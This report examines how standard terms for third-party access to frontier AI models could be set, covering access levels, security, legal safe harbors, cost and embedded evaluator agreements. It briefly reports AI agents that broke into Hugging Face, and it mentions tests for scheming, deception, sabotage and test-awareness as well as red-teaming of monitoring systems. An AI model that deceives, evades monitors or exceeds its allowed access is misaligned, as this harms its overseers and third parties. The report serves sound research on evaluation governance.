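# Who could coordinate standard terms for researchers' access to frontier AI models

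## What structured access is and what a coordinating body would do

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when its developer builds it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep most of these models closed. They hold the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, and everyone else uses the model through an interface the company runs. Outsiders who want to study a closed model, whether university scientists or professional AI testing organisations, have to accept the company's terms. Those terms differ between companies, and sometimes between two testers working with the same company. An access protocol would replace them with written rules on who gets access, to what, for how long, under which safeguards, and what researchers may publish. Several kinds of institution could write and run such a protocol for many developers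 at once, and their supporters disagree about which one should.

### Access without handing over the model

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named an arrangement that some developers had already adopted. Structured access means "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user." People use the model through an interface or at a site that its holder manages, and they never receive the model itself. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from getting around the use controls, for instance by retraining the model or building a copy of it.

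Structured access lets people use a model, for example by sending it prompts and reading the answers, without giving them the model file, which they could inspect, alter and pass on. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens some rooms of a building. His early example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Approved users sent it text through a web page or an API (application programming interface, a channel through which one program sends requests to another). OpenAI kept the weights, banned uses such as spam, and could cut off anyone who broke the rules.

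Under open release, the developer publishes the weights and anyone may download them. Researchers can then study the model as deeply as they want without asking permission. But the developer cannot withdraw it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Partial releases also work poorly. Researchers at Microsoft, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, published the model without the final piece of code needed to generate text. According to Shevlane, users either got no output from the model or found substitute code online and had full use of it.

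Ordinary customer access is closer to structured access than it may look, since paying customers and researchers often use the same API. A customer wants good answers and may welcome a newer version of the model, but a researcher may need the same version for a year, the probabilities the model assigns to each word, or the outputs that the company's filters block. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane proposed special logins that would give researchers deeper access than commercial users have, and a system in which researchers submit code and get back only the results of running it on the model.

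In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) used a literature review and interviews to study "minimal sufficient access", the least access with which a researcher can still do the work. They found that it varies a great deal by field. Most testing of what models can do required little more than the ability to send prompts. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its outputs, often required reading and changing the model's internals.

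Structured access leaves the developer in charge of who may study its products. Shevlane acknowledged this drawback but answered that a government, a civil society body or a neutral third party could set the rules instead. He also doubted that open release distributes power as well as its supporters think, because each user gains the freedom to do as they like, but users as a group gain no say over how anyone else uses the technology. His first answer works only if an outside body takes on the decisions, and developers have so far kept most of them.

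### Who asks for access, and what they want to learn

Academics seeking access are mostly external researchers, who study a developer's models from outside and often have no contract with it. Their research topics include bias, privacy, disinformation and copyright.

Third-party evaluators are organisations, separate from the developer, that test a model or check the developer's safety claims. METR, a nonprofit, measures how far AI systems can carry out substantial tasks by themselves. Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes what such evaluators try to find out: whether a model could help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack, whether it tends to deceive or sabotage, whether its safeguards survive a determined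 attack, and how much practical help it would give a malicious person. The study was done for the British defence think tank RUSI, with support from Google.

An auditor is more concerned with whether the company did what it said it would. The same organisation may do both jobs, but an audit relies more on documents, records and interviews with staff. Government testers care most about threats to national security. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers.

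How much access a researcher needs depends on the question, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) by NTIA, an agency in the US Commerce Department. Someone checking whether an application discriminates unlawfully may need only its inputs and outputs. At the other extreme, the research group ARC told NTIA that auditors should be able to simulate the access a criminal would have after stealing the model's parameters.

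Some outsiders want to use the model rather than study it. A forum post from mid-2026, *Model access for third-parties*, argues that safety groups outside the companies need the best models as labour to speed up their own research. One commenter replied that studying a model matters about as much and requires different kinds of access, such as the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen data) and to see its internals. OpenAI's scheme ChatGPT for Academic Researchers serves people who want to use the model. R&D World describes it as offering model access, training and hands-on support for scientific work. Terms written for these users would do little for someone testing the model for deception.

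### Black box, grey box, white box

*Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks an access decision into which parts of a model to share, what people may do with them, and who gets access. Most writers describe the first two on a scale from black-box to white-box access. The definitions here follow *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

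Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. The evaluator sees how the model behaves only on the prompts she tries. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access gives the evaluator the whole system, including the weights and the activations, which are the values passing through the network as it works. The evaluator can also retrain the model and see what changes.

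Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability that the model did not happen to show, but it also reveals more about the model. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities alone can let a skilled outsider work out a model's size and parts of its design, though they think technical and legal safeguards can contain most of the risk. The terms for levels of access are also used inconsistently. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning in white-box access, whereas Hurel and colleagues, who draw on the same taxonomy, list fine-tuning on custom datasets under grey-box access. Two parties could therefore agree on "grey-box access" and expect different things.

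### What developers offer academics

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program is open to people currently affiliated with a university or other research organisation, and to nonprofits that do research. It grants up to $1,000 in API credits, which last 12 months and work on any publicly available model. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the company judges whether a proposal fits the programme's research priorities and whether the applicant and institution are genuine. It decides on applications four times a year. OpenAI's usage policies still apply to safety researchers, and anyone who thinks the company suspended their account in error can appeal through its help centre.

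Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program has a narrower purpose. According to *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), it gives credits, again normally $1,000, for work on AI safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority. Staff review applications on the first Monday of each month. They may reject an application for any reason, and they don't reply to unsuccessful applicants or explain rejections, because thousands of applications sometimes arrive in a single week. The credits cover only standard models; non-public models go to a "very limited number" of partners who test them before release. Researchers who attack the model to find its weaknesses get no exemption from the usage policy, though those who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to start an internal approval process.

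Both programmes make ordinary customer access cheaper. Neither gives an academic anything deeper than a customer could buy.

The written terms are also incomplete. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, compared ten access programmes for academics, including both of these, as they stood in September 2026. Nine stated who could apply. Six did not state how long access lasted, seven reported nothing about use or results, and between five and seven left it unclear who was liable for what users did. The last figure is a range because Lavinda, working alone, used a model-assisted process to code the documents twice, and the two passes disagreed on liability. She also followed one award at a US university, where she was the researcher in charge. The provider had given her a 25-seat workspace, but university policy required clearance even for free AI tools, and 18 days after her request she had received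 only an automated ticket. One case proves little about universities in general, but it shows that a researcher may need further approval after the developer's.

### What the lack of common terms costs

The most obvious burden is negotiation. If ten evaluators each had to reach terms with five developers, they would need fifty agreements; a shared protocol would need fifteen signatures. Charnock and colleagues expect common standards to cut the time both sides spend on terms, which is plausible, though they don't measure it. The negotiations can be difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, from October 2026, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

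In November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that each agreement had different terms and that in many cases OpenAI could approve the team members. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer. Some of the differences also have a good reason. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains that Goodfire will analyse models during training while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, jobs that need different materials. A sensible protocol would let access vary with the research question but try to stop it from varying with how well each evaluator bargains.

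Uneven access also makes results hard to compare. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, while some assessments of other models last more than 20 business days. In the comments under *Model access for third-parties*, one participant noted that METR had publicly reported testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails; another wrote that Apollo had no access to a version of Anthropic's Fable without the filters on AI research. A report of no alarming behavior would mean something different in each case. Readers may not learn of the difference. Another commenter thought evaluators had good reason to keep special access quiet, because other groups might press the developer for the same. Later researchers may also be unable to check the result. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher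 access to closed foundation models*, found that most of the six developers they studied did not keep model versions stable or label them clearly enough for others to reproduce the work.

Harrington and Vermeulen warn that a developer that picks its own researchers can favour work that suits its priorities or threatens its business less. They cite researchers who tested whether the image generator Midjourney would produce copyright-infringing pictures and lost several paid accounts without a refund. Bucknall and Trager found that researchers dropped whole lines of work because they could not get suitable models. Someone still has to select researchers, because an evaluator given a model without safeguards could misuse it, and one who works for several companies could carry know-how between them. NTIA concluded that such risks call for vetting, but whether the company under study should do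 it remains an open question.

### Six functions of coordination

A coordinating body is an institution that writes, applies or polices access protocols shared by several developers. "Coordination" covers six separate jobs:

1. Writing the terms: what each kind of applicant may receive, under which safeguards, and what they may publish.
2. Deciding who qualifies: checks on an applicant's identity, competence, security and conflicts of interest.
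3. Deciding each request: whether this project justifies this depth of access to this model.
4. Hosting the access: running the servers, logins or secure rooms where the work happens.
5. Checking compliance on both sides: that researchers keep to the safeguards, and that the developer supplies the model version it promised.
6. Settling disputes: over a refusal, a suspended account, or a passage the developer wants out of a report.

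In its programme for academics, Anthropic itself does whichever of these jobs are done at all, but one organisation need not do them all. In the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a US public scheme, the National Science Foundation handled researchers' applications for credits that developers had donated, while the companies continued to run the models. The companies also kept some control over the terms. Harrington and Vermeulen record that OpenAI gave $1.25 million in credits for work on safety, evaluations and societal impacts, while Anthropic's credits excluded research on model safety. Shevlane's idea of a central repository for many developers' models would instead put most of the functions in one place.

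The jobs call for different strengths, so it helps to compare candidates on both capacity and legitimacy. Capacity is the staff, money, technical skill, security and speed a body needs to do the work. Hosting white-box access takes engineers and security strong enough to prevent theft of the model's weights. Even reading applications is a burden if a company as large as Anthropic cannot answer them all. Legitimacy gives developers, researchers and the public grounds to accept a body's decisions. It comes from independence, fair representation of those affected, open procedure and a legal mandate. A developer can host its own model better than anyone else can, but it is badly placed to judge a complaint against itself. A panel of retired judges might be well placed to judge that complaint but unable to host the model.

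## What a common access protocol has to settle

A protocol that several developers could sign needs clauses on nine matters: eligibility and vetting, depth of model access, accompanying information, time, security, legal protection, cost and computing resources, publication and redaction, and disputes. Researchers have worked out the clauses on depth, information, time and security in some detail. They have written much less about who pays, who may cut passages from a report and who hears complaints, although developers and outside researchers are likely to disagree most on these points.

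### Eligibility and vetting

The simplest eligibility rule sorts applicants into groups and gives each group certain kinds of access. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) argued that every developer should publish such a rule, which they called a Responsible Access Policy. The policy centres on a grid. Its rows are groups of users: governments and their AI institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public. Its columns are ways of using the model, from a chat window through fine-tuning to downloading the weights. For each combination, the developer would record whether the evidence suggests that access is safe and useful, that the risks outweigh the benefits, or neither yet. The developer would also commit in advance to conditions for granting and withdrawing access.

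Kembery and Reed wrote for individual companies, so their proposal could leave each developer with its own grid. They noted that OpenAI's safety framework at the time reserved dangerous models for trusted parties but gave no criteria for deciding who was trusted. A common protocol would have to supply those criteria, including a definition of "research organisation" that clearly includes or excludes a two-person nonprofit, a newspaper's data team, or a university laboratory that takes money from a rival developer.

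Vetting then looks at each applicant. Bucknall and Trager suggest tiers of trust, with shallow access for many researchers and deeper access for those who sign confidentiality agreements and show that they can protect what they see. A board independent of the company's research could decide case by case. They concede that someone would first have to settle what counts as research and how to sort people fairly. Hurel and colleagues add security screening of staff and a check of the evaluator's security before access begins.

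A commercial testing firm can prepare for such checks once and reuse the work. A university group with a single project may have no security staff, so it could fail the vetting even if it meets every eligibility rule. An agreement among developers to accept one another's checks would do little for that group, which would gain more if whoever hosts the model also supplied the secure environment.

### Depth of model access

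Bucknall and Trager tried to establish what researchers need partly by counting what they had used. In April 2023 they collected the safety papers that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller organisations, Redwood Research and Conjecture, had published since 2020. They added relevant papers that cited these, which brought the total to 66, and recorded by hand what each team had done with its model. They also interviewed 12 researchers, nearly all for about half an hour. They sorted access into five kinds:

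- sampling, which means sending prompts and collecting outputs, sometimes with the probability of each word;
- fine-tuning;
- inspecting the model's internals, such as its activations;
- modifying those internals, for instance switching off one part to see what changes;
- supporting material, such as training data, snapshots from earlier in training, and "model families", sets of related models that differ in one respect such as size.

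Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 used models that their own organisation had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers did, while ten used open models and five used an API. A third of the papers on evaluation relied on an API alone, but no paper on interpretability or on alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) did.

These counts reflect what researchers did with the access they had, which may have been much less than they needed. The sample covers only safety research and leans towards company work because it started from company publications. The interviews give some evidence of how access limited research. Seven of the 12 interviewees, all from universities, said that access determined which projects they took on. One wanted to study how a model keeps track of what a variable name stands for. The open models did this too poorly to be worth studying, and companies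 gave no access to the internals of the large commercial models that did it well.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" offering more information about each model, word probabilities, control over how the model chooses words, stable versions, fine-tuning, and access to model families. They left out inspecting and modifying a model's internals, because these are sensitive and the methods for studying them were immature. Their design would therefore have suited most evaluators but not interpretability researchers. They were judging the situation in 2023, so anyone drafting a protocol now would have to reconsider whether to include access to internals. There is still little experience to draw on. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

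### Accompanying information and time

Charnock and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of access for dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause large-scale harm. Its three dimensions are depth of access, information about the model, and the time the evaluator gets. They combined these into access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | When it might suit |
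|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompts and outputs, including the model's written reasoning; versions from several points in training; a version without training to refuse harmful requests; safety filters on or off | Topics included in and excluded from the training data; the developer's standing instructions to the model; the tools it can use; the design and performance of its safeguards; the developer's statements about its own test results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
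| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; word probabilities; control over how the model chooses words; the filters' responses | Settings for running the model and connecting it to tools; a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 (white-box) | Reading and changing activations; gradients, the signals that guide changes to the weights in training; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; direct access to the filters | The make-up of the training data and how the developer selected it; full internal test reports and transcripts; the thresholds at which filters act; rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, where the release decision depends on the results |

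Charnock and colleagues matched each access level to their reading of the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. They relied on public reports, so they may have underestimated the access some developers already give. Their labels are also imprecise. AL1 is labelled "minimal information", but it includes the design of the safety filters, which they class elsewhere in the paper as substantial disclosure. A developer that agreed to AL1 based on its label might have to disclose more than it expected.

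To interpret a model's behavior, evaluators need information about its training and instructions. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, it may lack the knowledge or it may be following an instruction to refuse, and an evaluator who can read the developer's instructions can better tell which. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who explained a model's odd behavior by the way its developer had trained it, and learned after publication that the developer had not trained it that way. Some developers disclose only an attestation. OpenAI, for example, once attested that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The attestation was useful, but METR could not have checked it without seeing those results.

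According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who get one to three weeks can usually find only the obvious problems, because they have to rely on existing tests. With more time, they can build tests for the particular model, fix what breaks and run everything again. Longer access takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The developer may also keep changing the model, so that the evaluator tests a version that is never released. The time clause therefore has to specify a model version as well as a number of days. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees passed on complaints that OpenAI swapped models partway through people's analyses without telling them.

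More access on one dimension only sometimes makes up for less on another. Evaluators who can see word probabilities need fewer samples for a reliable estimate, which can save time. But extensive documentation is of little use to an evaluator with a week to test the model, and some hidden behaviors are very hard to detect from outputs, however much the evaluator knows about the training data. A protocol would do better to set a minimum for each dimension than to let developers offset one against another.

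### Security conditions

Hurel and colleagues cover security most fully. Their RUSI taskforce drew on 39 experts and held three online workshops between October and December 2025. Participants included evaluators, cybersecurity specialists, policy researchers and people from frontier developers. Google supported the work, which gives it some connection to the rules for testing its own models, although Hurel and colleagues state that their views are not necessarily Google's.

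Their main tool is an "Access–Risk Matrix" of types of access against types of risk. The summary counts six types of access and the main text seven, while the matrix itself has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data. They range from sending prompts, through reading and changing the model's internals, to using the computers that run it. The seven risk categories are:

- theft of the model;
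- learning enough to rebuild it;
- tampering with it;
- getting round its safeguards;
- accidental leaks;
- stolen login details;
- access that continues after the work ends.

A further column covers the real-world harm that someone might go on to do with the model.

A "high" rating means the type of access is a primary route to the harm, and an attacker would find the harm much harder to cause without it. "Medium" access helps substantially but isn't the primary route, and "low" access contributes little or only indirectly. Sending prompts gets a high rating for bypassing safeguards and a medium one for theft. Reading the model's internals gets a high rating for theft and for accidental leaks. Changing the internals gets four high ratings, and Hurel and colleagues consider it the riskiest type of access overall.

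The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They had few public incidents to work from, and most of those did not involve outside evaluation. In one incident that did involve approved researchers, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to them in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on a public file-sharing network. Because Meta had given out the weights, the case is a better argument against doing that than against allowing access through an interface.

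Hurel and colleagues then list technical, procedural and contractual safeguards and assign responsibility for each set. The developer is responsible for all the technical safeguards, such as isolated computing environments and logins that expire automatically. The developer and evaluator share all the contractual duties, including reporting breaches and destroying data afterwards, and nearly all the procedural ones. No duty falls to the evaluator alone. The list has no separate entry for tampering, which is odd because changing a model's internals is the type of access that worries them most. They do list fine-tuning in an isolated environment as a defence against getting round safeguards, and this would partly protect against tampering too.

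For the longer term, they propose three "pillars". The first is a common vocabulary, for which they suggest AL1 to AL3 as a starting point. The second is common practice for granting, monitoring and revoking access, including a rule that evaluators ask for no more access than a test requires. The third is feedback, in which developers and evaluators would pool what they learn from security incidents and use it to revise the matrix.

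The taskforce deliberately left "sufficient access" undefined. A developer could adopt all of the taskforce's safeguards and still give evaluators too little access, so the security clause only makes sense alongside minimums for depth, information and time.

### Legal protection

Researchers who probe a model without a contract can breach the developer's terms. NTIA lists claims over copyright, contract and the circumvention of technical controls among the risks. Several organisations that responded to its consultation asked for a safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow stated good-faith rules.

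In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed legal protection for good-faith safety research against lawsuits and technical protection against account suspensions. The technical protection matters because a company can end a project without suing. Its automated systems may flag a safety test as misuse and suspend the researcher's account, which cuts off access to the model.

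In 2026 HackerOne, which runs a platform where companies invite outsiders to report security flaws, released its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. The US Justice Department had decided in 2022 to stop seeking criminal charges against good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, argued that this policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. Someone who shows that a model gives dangerous advice, for example, may not have found a security flaw in the usual sense. Companies that adopt the framework display a banner on their HackerOne profile. They promise not to take legal action and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised research.

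That last promise goes further than agreeing not to sue, since a developer cannot waive a copyright holder's rights. But the framework is voluntary, and the commitments that CyberScoop quotes concern legal claims, so they would not solve the suspension problem. The protection also depends on what counts as good faith. Anthropic's disclosure policy limits it to testing "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability, which might exclude a study of how often a model flatters its users. The policy also bars researchers from revealing a flaw without notice from the company, though Anthropic says it supports public disclosure and wants only to coordinate the timing.

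A safe harbor protects people who study the publicly available product, but it doesn't give them deeper access. Researchers who sign an access agreement need equivalent protection in the contract, and they usually take on duties in return. For instance, Hurel and colleagues suggest requiring evaluators to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours if they discover a capability that could cause serious harm.

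### Cost, publication and disputes

Repeated testing costs money even at the shallowest level of access. Suppose a model misbehaves in about 1% of its answers, and a researcher wants to estimate that rate to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence. That takes about 9,500 runs (1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.002²). At an assumed ten cents a run, one measurement under one set of conditions costs $950, nearly all of the $1,000 in credits that OpenAI's and Anthropic's academic programmes typically offer. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees, a doctoral student, complained that experiments through an API became expensive once the results had to be statistically significant. More money may not be enough, because limits on how many requests a user may send can also keep a sample too small.

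Deeper access also costs the developer more, both for computing and for engineers to set it up and supervise it. The protocol has to specify who pays. If developers pay, small research groups can take part but depend on the goodwill of the company they are studying. If researchers pay, wealthy institutions will do most of the research. A common fund would reduce both this dependence and the advantage of wealthy institutions, but someone would have to decide how to divide it.

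A developer has good reason to keep a working method for defeating its safeguards out of print, and some reason to protect trade secrets, but it also has a commercial interest in avoiding bad news. If the publication clause lets the developer redact reports before publication, the developer can use that right for any of these purposes unless the clause restricts the grounds. Charnock and colleagues suggest a test for a related case, in which a developer sharing its internal test reports with evaluators could first redact sensitive information that is not core to the results. Drafters could apply the same test to the evaluators' own reports, but they would still have to settle who decides what is core. If each redaction were visibly marked, readers would at least know that something had been removed.

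Confidentiality conditions on access can also restrict publication. Bucknall and Trager would share the most sensitive information only with researchers who agree not to pass it on, and they acknowledge that this could prevent publication of results that rely on it. That would be a bigger problem for a doctoral student who needs a thesis than for a commercial evaluator.

Disputes get the least attention. Hurel and colleagues list contractual safeguards that include clauses on intellectual property, breach notices and termination, but no procedure for an evaluator who thinks the access was inadequate. Kembery and Reed propose that developers name the people accountable for access decisions, which would give researchers someone inside the company to complain to. Bucknall and Trager considered a trusted third party as an intermediary between developers and researchers, but warned that it might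 break competition law, make it harder for newcomers to enter AI research, or concentrate power in the leading companies.

### An illustrative request

In a hypothetical case, four university researchers want to find out whether a model can distinguish a safety test from ordinary use. They ask for eight weeks of access to its activations before release, but the developer plans to release the model six weeks after their access would begin.

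The parties may disagree about which access level a request for selected activations falls under. Hurel and colleagues place access to selected activations at AL2 and full access at AL3. Charnock and colleagues include some activations in their description of grey-box access, but leave them out of the list for AL2 and mention them again only at AL3. One developer could therefore in good faith treat the request as routine and another as exceptional. Both would have good reason to be careful, since reading internals carries those high risk ratings for theft and accidental leaks.

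Eight weeks of access is 40 business days, twice the minimum in AL1 and AL2. If vetting takes three weeks, the contract four and the technical set-up one, the researchers start in week nine and finish in week 16. A 30-day review of their paper then runs past week 20.

If the model needs 16 specialised AI chips around the clock for 56 days, computing costs $64,512 (21,504 chip-hours at $3 each). Adding 30 days of the developer's engineering time at $1,000 a day brings the total to $94,512, excluding the researchers' salaries. If the chips run only ten hours each business day, the computing cost falls to $19,200 and the total to $49,200.

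The table takes the request through each clause, with two answers that a reasonable developer could give.

| Clause | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility and vetting | Checks identity, competence and conflicts of interest; the university vouches for the team's security | Also screens each person, and excludes anyone who worked for a rival in the past year |
| Depth | Read-only access to activations from ten chosen layers, through a remote interface | Activations from every layer, but only at the developer's office |
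| Information | A description of the model's structure and the stages of its training | The same, plus internal results on whether the model recognises tests |
| Time | 40 business days on one fixed version, continuing after release | 20 business days before release and 20 after it, with early findings due in between |
| Security | Logged sessions; accounts that expire on day 40; no raw activations leave the server | Machines with no outside connection; staff check all notes and files that leave the room |
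| Legal protection | No lawsuit or suspension for work within the agreed plan; help with third-party claims | The same promise for its own claims only; researchers report any dangerous capability within 24 hours |
| Cost and computing | Pays the full $94,512 | Pays $30,000 for its engineers; a research grant covers $64,512 for computing |
| Publication and redaction | 30 days to review; may remove only security details and trade secrets, and marks each cut | 60 days to review; may also delay publication until it has fixed a flaw |
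| Disputes | An outside arbitrator rules within five business days, and the access clock stops meanwhile | A senior employee outside the project team rules first, with an outside appeal after that |

Some of these differences balance out. Developer B shows researchers more of the model but requires them to work in a locked room, which may suit a team that lives nearby but rule out one that lives far away. A protocol could leave that choice open. It has less reason to leave the dispute clause open, because the work has a fixed end date. Suppose the developer's monitoring flags an unusually large volume of data on day 15, and the company suspends the team with 25 business days left. If the suspended days still count and the appeal takes six weeks, the researchers can win it and still have no time left to use the model.

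## Each developer agreeing its own terms with evaluators

Developers can sign a separate contract with each evaluator instead of adopting a common protocol. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI did this for embedded evaluation, a new arrangement in which an evaluator's staff work inside the company and use some of its internal systems. OpenAI's main argument for varying its terms is that nobody yet knows what the standard terms should be.

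### The case for trying terms before fixing them

OpenAI made this argument in November, when critics attacked its agreements. The company said there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said OpenAI expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time and share what it learned, so that the industry could work out best practices. Anthropic also acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

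The argument is stronger because the science of evaluation is unsettled. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, said it is very hard to ensure that test results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. If specialists are still arguing about what a good evaluation is, they can't be sure how much access it requires. A protocol written now would contain much guesswork, and its signatories would all have to agree to any correction.

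Developers also know things about their own systems that outsiders don't. An evaluator who wants to find out whether training rewarded deception may not know which records the company keeps, or which ones would help answer the question. The company's engineers do, and they can work out terms that cover those records.

Developers also have secrets to protect. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models from METR's embedded team partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's own staff. But METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, for public models, and had later probed its public-facing infrastructure. METR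 believes they reached nothing sensitive, and no developer's secrets are known to have leaked. Still, the incidents help explain why a company would want to judge each evaluator's security for itself.

Separate contracts are also quick to agree. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR 33 days after its chief executive promised embedded evaluators, and OpenAI announced four agreements 65 days after its own promise. Negotiating among several developers and all their evaluators would probably have taken longer. But some of the speed came from earlier dealings. METR's list of publications shows that it had already reviewed all or part of three Anthropic risk reports, and that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. An evaluator new to the company would have no such history, which is one reason private contracts tend to favour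 organisations that developers already know.

### From the summer pilot to the November agreements

Outside testing used to focus on the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside teams, going back to GPT-4, used their own methods to assess a particular capability in early versions of its models. For GPT-5, the subjects included deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. An embedded evaluator can also study what the company's training rewards, what its monitoring catches, and what its employees think is going wrong.

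OpenAI tried this on a small scale from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The broadcaster CNA reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring, with what the two nonprofits called "a deep level of access". OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the break-in that summer. OpenAI at first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

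On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The first step of his plan was to put independent evaluators inside the companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged the same day that his company would do the same, and promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Neither man had to define the phrase, and the parties later argued about what it meant.

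Ten days later OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, describes the two definitions on which the document is built. A "safety claim" is a specific, testable assertion about a model, together with its conditions and assumptions. A "safety case" combines such claims to argue that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and states what risk remains. OpenAI wanted several assessors to take different parts of its safety cases according to their expertise, and to check whether the evidence held up, whether staff had kept to the conditions, and whether training rewarded deception or cheating. It also wanted assessors with grey-box access to test its safeguards against attack.

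The document says access should let assessors "challenge our assumptions, identify risks we may have missed, and reach their own conclusions". It also lets developers request redactions and gives them time to fix problems before assessors publish. Delaying publication makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less sense for a finding that the company's safety case is weak, because nobody can use that finding in an attack.

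On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". A company could meet the pledge to work with an evaluator by giving evaluators free access to its offices, or by hiring an auditor to read its policies for a week.

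Anthropic had by then named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. The choice raised a question about independence because the two companies already ran a joint business group and Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. On 15 October, Anthropic announced the agreement with METR, which goes further than anything else either company has published.

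Anthropic also said it was developing three tiers of evaluator, which Reuters describes:

- First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.
- Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact their reports, and they may challenge the redactions in public.
- Third-tier evaluators have employee-like access and publication rights similar to those of the second tier. METR is in this tier.

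SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, started in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

The tiers are the closest thing either company has to an access protocol of its own. Oddly, the evaluators who see the least have the least freedom to publish, although they have the fewest secrets to give away. That makes sense if the tiers measure how far Anthropic trusts an evaluator. But Anthropic then judges the work of evaluators who are reviewing it and hoping to move up a tier, and a harsh first report might hurt their chances. A common protocol could reduce this problem by listing in advance what an evaluator has to do to move up.

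OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the company did not mention Altman's September pledge, which had promised more.

### The terms side by side

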